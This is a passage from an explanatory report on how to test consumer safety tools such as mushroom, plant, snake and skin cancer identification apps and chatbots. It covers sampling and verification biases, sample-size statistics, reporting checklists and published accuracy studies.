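The table applies this to the familiar 1,000 mushrooms, 50 of them dangerous, with specificity held at 90%.

| Look-alikes among the dangerous items | Sensitivity | Misses | "Safe" verdicts that are wrong |
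|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 94% | 2.9 | 1 in 296 |
| Four fifths | 68% | 16.2 | 1 in 54 |

Foragers mostly leave distinctive poisonous species in the ground and pick the dangerous ones that look edible, so the second row is closer to what they would experience. The share of look-alikes will depend on who is asking. A parent whose toddler has eaten a mushroom from the lawn did not choose it because it looked edible, and a walker who photographs fungi out of curiosity may prefer colourful ones.

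The mix can also change which of two apps scores higher. A second app that catches 90% of both kinds would score 90% on either test set, below the first app's 94% on the easy set but above its 68% on the hard one. The two apps would score the same if 21% of the dangerous items were look-alikes.

A tester can avoid much of this problem by reporting sensitivity separately for each species, or at least separately for look-alikes and distinctive species. Readers can then put their own value of *w* into the formula. For medical tests, Lachs and colleagues similarly recommended that researchers describe their patients' symptoms and analyse suitable subgroups. Specificity should also be reported separately, because an app may recognise chanterelles easily but raise an alarm over most edible white mushrooms, and a test set full of chanterelles would then overstate its specificity.

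### Who took the photographs, and whether they are new

An expert photographing a mushroom for a reference collection typically shows the underside of the cap and the whole stem, including the base. A forager's snapshot from above leaves out the cup at a death cap's base, so a mushroom that is distinctive in the expert's photograph can look like another species in the forager's. A test set of experts' photographs can therefore be too easy even if it contains the right species in the right proportions.

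In medical imaging, Barioni, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* that software which excels under tightly controlled conditions may fail on images from other scanners or from routine practice. They distinguish robustness to new equipment from robustness to a new mix of patients, because each needs its own test. An equivalent test for a phone app would compare its results on the experts' pictures with its results on pictures of the same specimens taken by ordinary users with several ordinary phones.

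Another fault, contamination, occurs when test cases were in the tool's training data. The tool may then reproduce a memorised label without being able to recognise a new specimen. Suppose an app catches 70% of dangerous mushrooms in new photographs and all of them in photographs it was trained on. If 40% of the test photographs of dangerous mushrooms come from the training data, its measured sensitivity will be 82%.

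Even after identical files are removed, the training and test sets can contain different pictures of the same mushroom, because people often upload several. The software can then match the background of leaves and moss. To prevent this, the tester has to keep all the pictures of a specimen in the same set. An outside tester usually can't inspect a commercial chatbot's training data, which could include any public collection of labelled photographs or any written medical cases published with their answers. The safest course is to take new photographs and keep them private until the test is over. This also prevents a chatbot that can search the web from finding the original page and its label.

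Contamination can also affect tests that don't involve software. *Canine olfactory detection of SARS-CoV-2-infected humans*, a review of research on dogs trained to smell COVID-19, added a question to its quality checks about whether the final test samples were guaranteed to be new to the dogs. A dog that had already smelled the samples could succeed by remembering them individually.

Studies of medical AI often don't test the software on outside data. *Cancer Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning for Supporting Early Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2025 review, rated 94% of its 34 studies at high risk of bias in how they had tested the software, typically because they had not used external data. Their results may still be right, but readers can't tell how much of the measured accuracy would hold elsewhere.

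### When nobody checks the "safe" verdicts

Studies of tools in real use face a further problem, because researchers can often check only some of the verdicts. Doctors, for example, are more likely to take a biopsy after an alarm than after an all-clear. The resulting error is called verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical cancer screening programme of 500 people.

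| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Expected if everyone had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of those with normal scans had a biopsy, and one in eight of those biopsies found cancer. The Begg and Greenes correction takes the cancer rate among the biopsied people in each group and applies it to the whole group. Two thirds of the 100 people with abnormal scans gives about 67 cancers, and one eighth of the 400 with normal scans gives 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

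*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that the correction assumes the decision to verify is random once the test result is known. But someone whose mole an app has called low risk may still see a doctor because it has started to bleed. If most of the people verified after a low-risk result are like this, cancer will be more common among them than among the people who stayed at home, and the correction will overstate the number of missed cancers. More elaborate methods can account for recorded symptoms, but the study's own data can't show whether unrecorded reasons also affected who was verified.

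If the assumption holds, the predictive values need no correction. In the example, 35 of the 40 people with normal scans who had a biopsy were free of disease, so 87.5% is a fair estimate of the negative predictive value for all 400. A tester can make the assumption true by choosing at random which "safe" verdicts to check. This is far cheaper than checking all of them, although people still have to agree to the biopsy.

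Random checking does not help much if it finds only a few misses. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the corrected sensitivity is unstable.

| Misses found among the 40 biopsies after a normal scan | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

A different biopsy result for one person in 500 can shift estimated sensitivity by more than ten percentage points. A study of self-collected swabs for cervical disease, in which 122 of 435 women had the reference examination, reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. If one verified woman with a negative swab had turned out to have the disease, the figure would have been 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans had 32 verified misses, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved its sensitivity of 65% by only three points. The stability of the estimate depends more on the number of misses found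 than on the number of people enrolled. A good safety tool produces few misses, so its sensitivity is especially hard to measure this way.

Some studies check positive results against one reference standard and negative results against a weaker one. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple elbow test for ruling out fractures. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while those who passed were due only a follow-up telephone call, with an X-ray if their answers raised concern. Because 181 of the patients who passed had an X-ray anyway, de Groot and colleagues could recalculate the results using X-rays alone. The negative predictive value fell below the 97% the test needed to be useful. In the 218 evaluations mentioned earlier, using different reference standards for positive and negative results raised the odds ratio by a factor of about 2.2. De Groot and colleagues advise reporting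 the results separately for each standard.

Unverified "low risk" moles are a central difficulty in evaluating skin apps. Mushroom apps have partly the reverse problem, because users throw away mushrooms the app labels poisonous and nobody learns how many of those warnings were false. Users eat the mushrooms it labels safe, but a mild stomach upset may never be recorded.

Confirming the correct answer for every case before testing avoids verification bias but sometimes introduces spectrum bias. An archive of biopsied moles, for example, has a confirmed diagnosis for every picture, but it includes only moles that somebody found suspicious enough to remove. A test drawn from it would leave out the harmless-looking moles that make up most of what people photograph.

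### When the reference standard is wrong

In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman sort the common biases into five groups: spectrum bias, the two kinds of verification problem, imperfect reference standards, and incorporation bias, in which the test's own result helps determine the correct diagnosis.

Even a small error rate in the reference standard can distort measured sensitivity when danger is rare. Suppose the expert who labels the 1,000 mushrooms recognises all 50 dangerous ones but wrongly labels 1% of the safe ones as dangerous. That adds, on average, 9.5 safe mushrooms to the 50 labelled dangerous. A perfect app would call them safe, but the tester would count them as misses and calculate a sensitivity of 50 out of 59.5, or 84%.

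Labeling errors can also hide real misses. If a developer trains an app on photographs from a website where people often confuse two species, and the tester takes labels from the same website, the app may repeat the mistake and the tester will mark it correct. Incorporation bias has a similar effect when users label their finds by picking from the app's suggestions, because some of the app's errors then become the answers the test counts as correct. Ransohoff and Feinstein insisted that researchers interpret the test and establish the diagnosis independently. In a mushroom test, the mycologist should therefore examine the specimen itself without knowing the app's answer, and should send doubtful specimens for DNA sequencing.

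### How many dangerous cases a test needs

A tool that misses nothing in a short test may still have a high miss rate. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent dangerous cases without a miss is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is known as the rule of three, and it works well once *n* is above about 30.

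| Dangerous cases without a miss | Miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the tool misses none of 15 dangerous cases, it could still be missing nearly one danger in five. The more usual two-sided interval gives a slightly higher limit of 22%. To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 dangerous cases with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss. The earlier calculation for deadly mushrooms required a sensitivity above 99.92%. Showing this would take about 3,750 deadly specimens with no misses.

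Only dangerous cases count towards these totals. If 5% of the mushrooms that people photograph are dangerous, collecting 3,000 dangerous ones without selecting for danger means examining 60,000 mushrooms. The Swiss checkpoints found lethal species in only about 77 harvests in 2014, and at that rate they would take 39 years to supply 3,000. If an advisor missed none of the cases from one year, that would rule out a miss rate above about 4%.

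These numbers are why testers so often collect their dangerous cases separately, from archives and field guides, despite the risk of spectrum bias. A reasonable compromise is to use realistic cases to find out which species people ask the tool about, and then gather many more specimens of the dangerous ones. The tester can then weight the results for each species by how often foragers pick it.

The formula also requires independent cases. Asking a chatbot about each of 15 mushrooms 20 times produces 300 answers, and the rule of three would then seem to limit the miss rate to 1%. But the answers about one mushroom will resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size,

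$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{kr}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

where *k* is the number of cases, *r* the number of repetitions and ρ the correlation between answers to the same case. If the answers never vary, ρ is 1 and the effective sample is still 15. If ρ is 0.5, it is about 29, and the tool could still be missing 10% of dangers. When there are no misses at all, the data can't reveal ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each case once.

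Repeating a question is useful because a chatbot may not always answer it the same way. If it calls a death cap safe in 1 of 20 attempts, a single attempt would probably miss the error. Repetition measures how consistent the answers are for those 15 mushrooms, but having only 15 limits what anyone can conclude about others. The same caution applies to written patient cases that a tester presents many times with small changes, to several moles on one patient, and to many photographs of one species, since testing an app on 3,000 pictures of death caps reveals very little about how it handles a deadly webcap.

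### What STARD-AI and QUADAS-3 ask of a study

Medical researchers have two kinds of checklist for these problems. STARD lists what a report of a diagnostic accuracy study should contain, and QUADAS is for judging how far the results can be trusted. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* warns against using STARD to appraise a study's design. A tester could honestly report that an app's sensitivity rests on 15 photographs from the web, and the study would still be poorly designed.

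Several STARD items nevertheless expose the faults described above. Under STARD, researchers should state whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series, how severe the disease was in those who had it, and what other conditions were found in those who did not. For a mushroom test, the last two items amount to a list of the dangerous species and a list of the safe ones. They should also report whether they set the threshold in advance, whether the people who determined the correct answers knew the test's results, how they handled unclear results, and how they chose the sample size. They should include the full cross-table so that readers can calculate whatever measure they need.

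Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published STARD-AI, the version of STARD for AI, in September 2025 in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. According to Barioni and colleagues, it keeps the core of STARD and adds items specific to AI, including where the data came from, how people labelled and processed them, and whether the researchers evaluated the software on external data. It also covers fairness, including whether the tool works equally well for different groups of people. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, notes that the extra items make the checklist long, which may put researchers off, and that it will need regular updates as AI changes.

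The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3, which Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published in February 2026, though EQUATOR's STARD page still points readers to QUADAS-2. Reviewers use QUADAS-3 to judge the risk of bias under four headings: participants, index test (the test under study), target condition and analysis. Under the first three, they also judge applicability, meaning how well the study matches the review's question.

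QUADAS-3 also requires reviewers to describe an ideal trial before they judge any real one. For a mushroom app, several thousand foragers might use their own phones to photograph everything they consider eating during a season, and hand every specimen to a mycologist who doesn't know the app's results. Nobody is likely to run that trial, but each way a real study departs from it is a possible source of bias. Reviewers now rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one rating to the whole study. This suits consumer tools because a study that takes its safe mushrooms from foragers' baskets and its dangerous ones from a museum's archive could report a trustworthy specificity but a badly inflated sensitivity.

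A version for AI, QUADAS-AI, is still in development according to *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability*, a 2026 review, although other reviewers have already published ratings under that name. One of their reviews, *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, reported high or unclear concerns about patient selection in 96% of its studies, largely because the patients might not represent those in practice. Such percentages are rough because the tool is unfinished, and "unclear" often means only that the researchers left something out of their report.

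### Questions for an audit

For a consumer tool, the checklists and the statistics above lead to the following questions.

1. Who uses the tool, what do they decide with it, and which of its answers count as "safe"?
2. Where did the dangerous cases come from, and what is the sensitivity for look-alikes or early, mild disease alone?
3. Do the safe cases include the ones that people are likely to confuse with dangerous ones?
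4. Did ordinary users take the photographs or write the descriptions?
5. Could the cases, or other pictures of the same specimens, have been in the training data?
6. Did the testers establish the truth in the same way for every case, or for a random sample of the "safe" verdicts, without knowing what the tool had answered?
7. How many independent dangerous cases were there, and what miss rate do they rule out?
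8. Did the testers fix the threshold, the wording of the questions and the treatment of unclear answers before they saw any results?
9. Which version of the tool did they test, and when?

Few audits will have a good answer to all nine questions, but a flawed audit can still be informative if the direction of its error is known. Easy cases, expert photographs and contamination all tend to raise measured sensitivity, so a test with these flaws can give strong evidence that an app is dangerous but only weak evidence that it is safe. For example, an app that misses a fifth of the distinctive poisonous species in experts' photographs is unlikely to do better on look-alikes that a forager photographs at home.

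## Photograph tests of mushroom and plant identification apps

Testers audit an identification app by showing it photographs of specimens that an expert has identified and counting how often it gives the right name. Published scores for plant and mushroom apps range from 6% to almost 99%. The scores vary with the testers' choice of species and photographs as well as with the quality of the apps.

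### Mushroom apps in 2026 and before

A 2026 study in *npj Science of Food* tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 mushroom species. The best tool gave a wrong name almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, a report in an Australian newspaper, the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple.

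The apple mistake is less worrying than it sounds, because the user will notice it. Labelling a poisonous mushroom as an edible species would be far worse, but the newspaper's error rates don't separate the two kinds of mistake. The best tool made roughly 15 errors per 100 photographs, and anywhere from none to all of them could be dangerous.

The best tool's score is also imprecise. It made 15 errors in 100 photographs, so its true error rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 24%. Luck probably helped it come first out of 12, so its score would tend to fall if someone repeated the test. About two photographs of each species are too few to show whether a tool reliably identifies any particular one.

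The newspaper adds that accuracy falls sharply when undergrowth hides part of the mushroom, when the light is poor, when the mushroom is still an unopened button, or when someone has cleaned it for cooking. Cleaning is a particular problem because it often removes the base of the stem, where a death cap has its cup, so a cook who checks an app only after cleaning the mushroom may already have thrown away the best evidence.

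Earlier mushroom apps scored much lower. In *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) tested Picture Mushroom, Mushroom Identificator and iNaturalist on photographs of 78 specimens sent to the poisons information centre and the botanic gardens in Victoria, Australia, in 2020 and 2021. An expert mycologist confirmed the species, and three researchers tested each app independently. Picture Mushroom did best, correctly identifying 49% of all specimens and 44% of the poisonous ones. The American Academy of Clinical Toxicology gives the range across the three apps as 30% to 44% for poisonous mushrooms and 27% to 67% for death caps.

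The death cap figures are the most important and probably the least precise. The weakest app's 27% and the strongest app's 67% would fit 4 and 10 correct identifications out of 15, the smallest total that gives both percentages. If there were 15 death caps, the 95% confidence intervals would be 8% to 55% for the weakest app and 38% to 88% for the strongest, so even the strongest might fail to recognise three death caps in five.

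These specimens were probably harder to identify than the mushrooms foragers usually pick. People send a mushroom to a poisons centre when somebody has eaten it or might have, and to a botanic garden when they can't identify it. The 49% may therefore understate how often the apps were right in everyday use, but the test is closer than most to the cases where a wrong answer matters.

Even the apps of 2021 still compare well with most people. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, a study of laypeople in Germany, participants identified an average of 2 of 12 local species (16.7%) and judged edibility correctly for 36%. Seven in ten could not list five fungi, and one in ten could not name any. But people who cannot identify a mushroom have a good reason not to pick it, and an app can remove that reason by supplying a name. According to the *Sentinel-Times* article, the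 software produces a ranked list of probabilities, but the user sees a single name with no indication of doubt.

### From wrong names to wrong "safe" verdicts

Picture Mushroom correctly named 44% of the poisonous specimens, so it could have called at most 56% of them safe, assuming a correct name always brings a correct warning. It could have called none of them safe if every wrong name was that of another poisonous species. Even a correct name may come with a wrong warning, since one of the experts in 张's report cautions that the data behind AI tools may contain mistakes. Hodgson and colleagues had reason to worry that many misses were dangerous, because they had seen an increase in poisonings after apps identified poisonous species as edible.

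A 2023 audit counted dangerous errors by four plant apps on 16 species of interest to foragers, 11 of them potentially toxic. For five of those 11 species, at least one app labeled the plant edible. If each app gave one verdict per species, between 5 and 20 of the 44 verdicts on potentially toxic plants were misses, for an average miss rate between 11% and 45%.

That range matters to anyone who hopes to be safer by consulting several apps. If only one app was wrong about each of the five plants, a forager who ate only what all four called edible would have avoided all five. If all four were wrong about the same five plants, checking the other three apps would have made the forager more confident but no safer. Apps trained on the same public collections of photographs may well make the same mistakes, so agreement among four apps is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

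*Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management of Snakebite Envenoming*, a 2026 review, includes a small exploratory test of three AI identification apps. The reviewers showed 24 photographs to one of them, Snake ID – reptile identifier.

| App's answer | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Right species | 2 |
| Wrong venomous species | 7 |
| Non-venomous | 10 |
| No snake found | 5 |

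The app named only 8% of the snakes correctly, but for seven others it named the wrong venomous species, which would still have warned the user. If all the snakes were venomous, as these categories suggest, the app gave a warning for 9 of 24 and called 10 harmless. Its sensitivity is 38% if the five blank answers count as failures to warn, and 47% if they are excluded. The reviewers also tried another app, AI.Nature, which returned no result for any of the 24 photographs. AI.Nature was therefore the safer of the two if the only errors counted are venomous snakes called harmless.

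Snake ID failed to give the right species for 22 photographs, and it gave a dangerous answer for 10 of them. That share was evidently much smaller for the software that won the 2023 FungiCLEF competition. There is therefore no standard fraction for converting a naming score into a miss rate. The miss rate also depends on which species the tool confuses and whether it tends to name common, harmless ones when its confidence is low.

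Two older studies of plant apps scored only the names the apps gave. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications ability to identify herbaceous plants* (Campbell et al., 2023) describes a 2021 test by Otter and colleagues in which three apps tried to identify 17 toxic plants. PlantSnap got one right and PlantNet got eight.

Campbell and colleagues' own test covered two toxic plants, foxglove and enchanter's nightshade, and scored leaves and flowers separately. PlantNet did better than PlantSnap on both parts of both plants, but no app identified either species consistently. Scoring the leaves separately makes sense for safety because a foxglove produces only leaves in its first year, and people have mistaken them for comfrey. Few would make that mistake if they saw the plant's tall spike of purple, bell-shaped flowers.

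### One plant app, 98.8% and 79.2%

Flora Incognita, a free plant app, had the best result in any of these tests. Rzanny and colleagues found that it correctly named 98.8% of 842 expert-identified photographs, making about ten errors. Botany One's *plant id apps can match expert botanists at species recognition* (2024) notes that the best apps in previous studies had reached about 87%. It suggests that the apps may have improved since then, and that the earlier studies may have understated accuracy by marking some correct answers wrong when an app used an older scientific name for the same plant.

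*Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (2026) later tested Flora Incognita and iNaturalist on wild plants in Alberta, Canada, to see whether surveyors could use the apps to record everything growing in a small plot. Flora Incognita named 79.2% correctly and iNaturalist 66.5%, both below the range the researchers had set for experts. Flora Incognita's error rate of about 21% was some 17 times its rate in the earlier test.

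Chance can't explain a gap that large. Ten errors in 842 photographs imply a true error rate between about 0.6% and 2.2% for photographs of that kind. An outdated version of the app is also an unlikely explanation, since the lower score comes from the later study. The main differences were in the plants and the photographs. A surveyor has to name whatever grows in the plot, including grasses and sedges that may not be in flower. Most of the species on which Flora Incognita scored below 73.5%, the average for apps in earlier research, were grass-like plants. If the experts in the earlier test worked from the photographs, the test set would have left out any picture that showed too little for an expert to identify the plant.

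The choice of test species can change an app's accuracy score. Of 112 species in Alberta, Flora Incognita identified 25 correctly every time. A tester who happened to pick only those 25 would have reported 100% accuracy for the same app in the same place.

The test also included seven species that Flora Incognita had not been trained to recognize. It could not identify these species, but it got the genus right in 61.5% of their photographs. The 79.2% seems to cover only the other 112 species. If the seven were counted as failures, and each species had about the same number of photographs, the score would fall to 74.5% and the app's lead over iNaturalist would shrink from about 13 percentage points to 8.

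Gaps of this sort are more dangerous in a mushroom app, because the app may mistake an unfamiliar deadly species for a familiar edible one. In 2021, Picek and colleagues listed three popular apps that recognised 900, 530 and 210 species of fungi. China alone has about 4,000 recorded species of large fungi, according to an expert in 张's report, and the scientific literature lists 400 to 600 of them as poisonous. An app with 210 species could not have covered all the poisonous ones. A photograph test limited to species on the app's own list would not expose this fault.

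### How much depends on the app

Scoring rules also affect the results. Campbell and colleagues complain that studies are hard to compare because researchers use so many different scoring systems. *The Best Fungi Identificaton Apps* (Common, 2026), a naturalist's test of six apps on ten British fungi, gives one point when an app's first suggestion is right and partial credit when the right species appears lower down, such as 0.6 points for fourth place. An app that always put the right species fourth would score 6 out of 10, even though a forager who read only its first suggestion would get the wrong species every time. An app that put the right species first for six fungi and never listed it for the other four would get the same score.

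Scoring is even more lenient when an app gets credit for naming the right genus. In Alberta, this raised Flora Incognita's score from 79.2% to 88.4%, so nearly half of its wrong answers were in the right genus. That may be good enough for a botanical survey, but it can be disastrous for mushrooms, because the genus *Amanita* contains both the death cap and Caesar's mushroom, a prized edible species.

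A chatbot's score can also depend on which grader marks its answers. *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark based on conversations with agricultural experts, includes a plant identification test graded by three other language models. Depending on the grader, GPT-4.1 scored 46% to 49%, GPT-4o 40% to 45% and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 35% to 38%. All three graders ranked the chatbots in the same order, but the strictest and most lenient scores for GPT-4o differed by about as much as GPT-4o differed from GPT-4.1. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what chatbots can do now.

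The following comparisons change one thing at a time, or come close to it.

| What changed | Comparison | Right names | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Worst and best of 12 tools on mushrooms, 2026 | under 10%, about 85% | more than 75 |
| App | PlantSnap and PlantNet on 17 toxic plants, 2021 | 6%, 47% | 41 |
| App | Weakest and strongest of three apps on death caps, 2023 | 27%, 67% | 40 |
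| App | iNaturalist and Flora Incognita in Alberta | 66.5%, 79.2% | 13 |
| Plants and photographs | Flora Incognita in Alberta and on expert-identified photographs | 79.2%, 98.8% | 20 |
| Scoring | Flora Incognita in Alberta, by species and by genus | 79.2%, 88.4% | 9 |
| Grader | GPT-4o, strictest and most lenient | 39.7%, 44.8% | 5 |

The largest gaps are between apps, mainly because some apps are very bad. The gap between two reputable plant apps was smaller than the gap between two test sets for a single app. The choice of app therefore matters a great deal to someone about to download the first one listed. Once the worst apps are excluded, a ten-point difference between apps tested in separate studies could easily come from the test sets alone.

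The effect of an app's age is harder to isolate. The best mushroom app identified 49% of specimens correctly in Hodgson and colleagues' 2023 study, and the best tool in the 2026 study got about 85% right. Some of that gain is probably real, given how much image recognition has improved since 2021. But the later study used different photographs and tested 12 tools instead of three, which gave it more chances of finding a good one. Its worst tool got under 10% right, far below the best app in the 2023 study, so a recent app is not necessarily a good one. Testing today's apps on Hodgson and colleagues' 78 specimens would give a cleaner comparison. This would take little work, but the testers would have to make sure that the photographs had not since entered any app's training data.

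A tester's choices can raise or lower an app's score. Common says his earlier comparison of plant apps was probably "a little kind" because most of the species were easy to recognise. For the fungi, he picked several harder ones, including a slightly mangled oily waxcap that he admits was "a bit mean". He also allowed only one clear photograph per fungus. His ten species include no *Amanita*, so the test doesn't measure whether an app can recognise a death cap. With only ten photographs, an app could name every fungus correctly and still be wrong about one in four fungi of similar difficulty.

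### What app stores promise and what foragers find

Few of these problems appear in the descriptions that people read before they download an app. The App Store's *Mushroom Identifier Fungus ID* offers "fast, accurate, and reliable" information to help users decide whether a mushroom is edible or toxic. The app claims a database of over 100,000 species, 20 times the estimate of all mushroom species cited in the Bern study of poisoned patients. A database of that size would have to consist mostly of fungi that nobody would pick to eat. Its size also doesn't show how many species the software can tell apart in a photograph.

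Another listing, for *Mushroom Identifier & ID Scan* on the App Store, advertises immediate insight into whether a mushroom is edible, toxic or inedible, and indicators that help users make decisions before they pick. A product described this way is offering safety advice, although the app also lists common look-alikes and gives a checklist of physical features to verify, which a cautious forager could use to catch a wrong name.

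Snake apps come with similar claims. The 2026 snakebite review found 17 that accepted photographs, and 13 of these were advertised as using AI. One was advertised as more than 100% accurate. For four others, the reviewers couldn't find out who had developed them or how accurate their software was, and all four had disappeared by the time the reviewers tried to test them. An audit can go out of date within months if the apps it covers disappear or change.

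User ratings are no better as a guide to accuracy. In October 2021, Mushroom Identificator had 4.3 stars out of 5 and Picture Mushroom had 4.2, yet Hodgson and colleagues found Picture Mushroom more accurate. Most users can't tell whether a name is right, so they may be rating the app's speed or appearance. An App Store review of Picture Mushroom describes a child and a grandmother who scanned some mushrooms within reach of the family dog. The app called them "very very poisonous", and the reviewer was grateful. The warning was probably useful whether or not it was true, since keeping the dog away did no harm. But nobody in the story checked whether the mushrooms were poisonous, and the reviewer would have been just as grateful for a false alarm.

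Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, argued in a 2024 report that companies should disclose their use of AI and constantly remind users that it makes mistakes. The group also wants companies to be liable when systems sold as sources of truthful information lead users to make harmful decisions.

Some experienced foragers have a better opinion of the apps. Vorderbruggen (2026), in *Mushrooming Easier*, calls mushroom apps "surprisingly good" and useful alongside other resources, though he would not trust them completely. He remains unimpressed by plant apps, and tells people who ask which ones to install that it doesn't matter as long as one of them is the Poison Control app.

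An experienced forager can have a good impression of an app with a dangerous miss rate. Suppose he checks the app against his own knowledge on 200 finds, 10 of them dangerous. If it recognises every safe mushroom but misses a fifth of the dangerous ones, it will be wrong twice and right 99% of the time. He will reasonably conclude that the app is very good. He can catch both errors himself, but a beginner using the same app on the same mushrooms could not.

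### What the photograph leaves out

Even a perfect set of photographs would omit much of what an expert uses. The *Sentinel-Times* article points out that an experienced picker considers a mushroom's smell and texture, what it is growing on and the time of year. Common adds how the gills attach to the stem, the colour of the spores, whether the flesh changes colour when bruised, and microscopic features. Rzanny and colleagues, quoted by Botany One, say that a botanist in the field combines identification keys, diagnostic features and tacit knowledge, while a single picture shows an app only some parts of the plant, in two dimensions.

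Some of the evidence missing from photographs is what separates a dangerous species from its edible look-alike. To take a spore print, a forager leaves the cap gills down on paper for several hours, until the falling spores leave a coloured mark. A death cap leaves a white print and a field mushroom a dark brown one. The yellow-staining mushroom, which is common in Victoria in autumn and makes people ill, can pass for a field mushroom until somebody scratches it and the skin turns bright yellow. One of the Chinese experts describes a poisonous mushroom that closely resembles the oyster mushroom but glows in the dark, which a photograph taken in daylight would not show.

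A photograph test can underrate an app for a careful user, who could catch many of its mistakes by taking several pictures, comparing the app's description with the specimen and making a spore print. It can overrate the app for a hurried user, whose blurred picture from above shows less than the tester's did. Dimitrova and colleagues consider the apps too inaccurate for safe use in either case. They would limit the apps to auxiliary or educational use, and never rely on them to decide whether a mushroom is edible or to rule out poisoning. They also cite the French health and food safety agency ANSES, which advises people not to eat mushrooms identified only with a phone app.

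A photograph test also can't measure how users choose among an app's answers, because no one in the test decides whether to eat the mushroom. Testers usually record one answer per photograph, but a user who doubts the first answer can take another picture. Suppose an app calls a particular death cap edible in one photograph out of five, and its answers to different photographs are independent. A test would record a miss rate of 20%. A forager who takes up to three pictures and eats the mushroom after the first "edible" has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of eating it. One who eats it only if all three answers are "edible" has a 0.8% chance (0.2³). Real answers about one mushroom would be less independent, which would bring the two figures closer together.

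## Clinical studies of skin cancer apps

Among consumer advisors, skin cancer apps are the ones researchers have studied most like medical tests, with patients, biopsies and, recently, a randomised trial. Most of the clinical evidence concerns one Dutch product, SkinVision, which rates a photograph of a skin lesion (a mole or other spot) as low or high risk. Few other products have comparable evidence. A European task force found 420 dermatology apps on sale, and only a fifth had any link to research indexed in PubMed, the main medical database, according to Dermatology Times.

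Some of these apps carry a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Until about 2020, developers could apply the mark themselves, without an independent inspection. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* cites an analysis of 41 AI skin apps, none of which had US FDA approval.

Most skin cancers are basal cell carcinomas, which grow locally and seldom kill. Melanoma made up only 4% of cases in an old World Health Organization estimate but causes up to three quarters of skin cancer deaths. If doctors catch it early, more than nine in ten patients survive at least five years. Most fatal misses are therefore melanomas, and an app's sensitivity for all skin cancers combined can be high even if it misses many of them.

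### The evidence up to 2020

Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) found nine studies of six named apps for *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*. Six of the studies, with 725 lesions, compared the app's result with a biopsy or, for some lesions, a specialist's diagnosis. The other three, with 407 lesions, compared it with a dermatologist's view of whether the lesion needed further investigation.

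The review's best-known result is a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% for SkinVision. Both figures come from one study of 108 lesions. Freeman and colleagues did not pool results across studies because they thought the studies too few and too poor. The app flagged 28 of 35 cancers and precancers, so the confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 63% to 92%. Only three of the 35 were melanomas. The app's original version flagged just 26% of the 35 as high risk. A revised version flagged 71%, and adding a questionnaire about the lesion raised this to 80%.

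The results for other apps were worse or less certain. In a study of 15 lesions, SkinVision's predecessor detected none of the five melanomas, or one if a "moderate risk" rating counted as an alarm. The US Federal Trade Commission had fined the marketers of two other apps in the review, MelApp and Mole Detective, for deceptive claims about accuracy.

Clinicians chose the lesions in five of the nine studies, and researchers took the photographs in seven. The other two used archived pictures. Most studies also left out lesions that the app couldn't assess. At a Dutch skin cancer awareness day, SkinVision failed to rate 90 of 199 lesions, even though researchers tried each one up to five times. A German study dropped 51 of its 195 lesions, 20 because of unusable images and 31 because the app gave conflicting ratings to different pictures of the same lesion. A user would consider conflicting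 ratings a failure, but they did not lower the app's score because the study excluded those lesions.

Freeman and colleagues also applied SkinVision's best melanoma figures, a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%, to a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 30 of whom had a melanoma. The app would miss about four melanomas and raise more than 200 false alarms. About 1 in 210 "low risk" results would be wrong. They expected the app to perform worse in real use.

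### How the developers replied

SkinVision responded that it had already helped to find more than 40,000 skin cancers and that this proved the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Porter's *Skin cancer detection apps 'cannot be relied on' for an accurate diagnosis*. But a count of cancers found can't establish sensitivity without a count of cancers missed. An app that found 40,000 cancers would have missed about 2,100 if its sensitivity were 95%, and about 17,000 if it were 70%.

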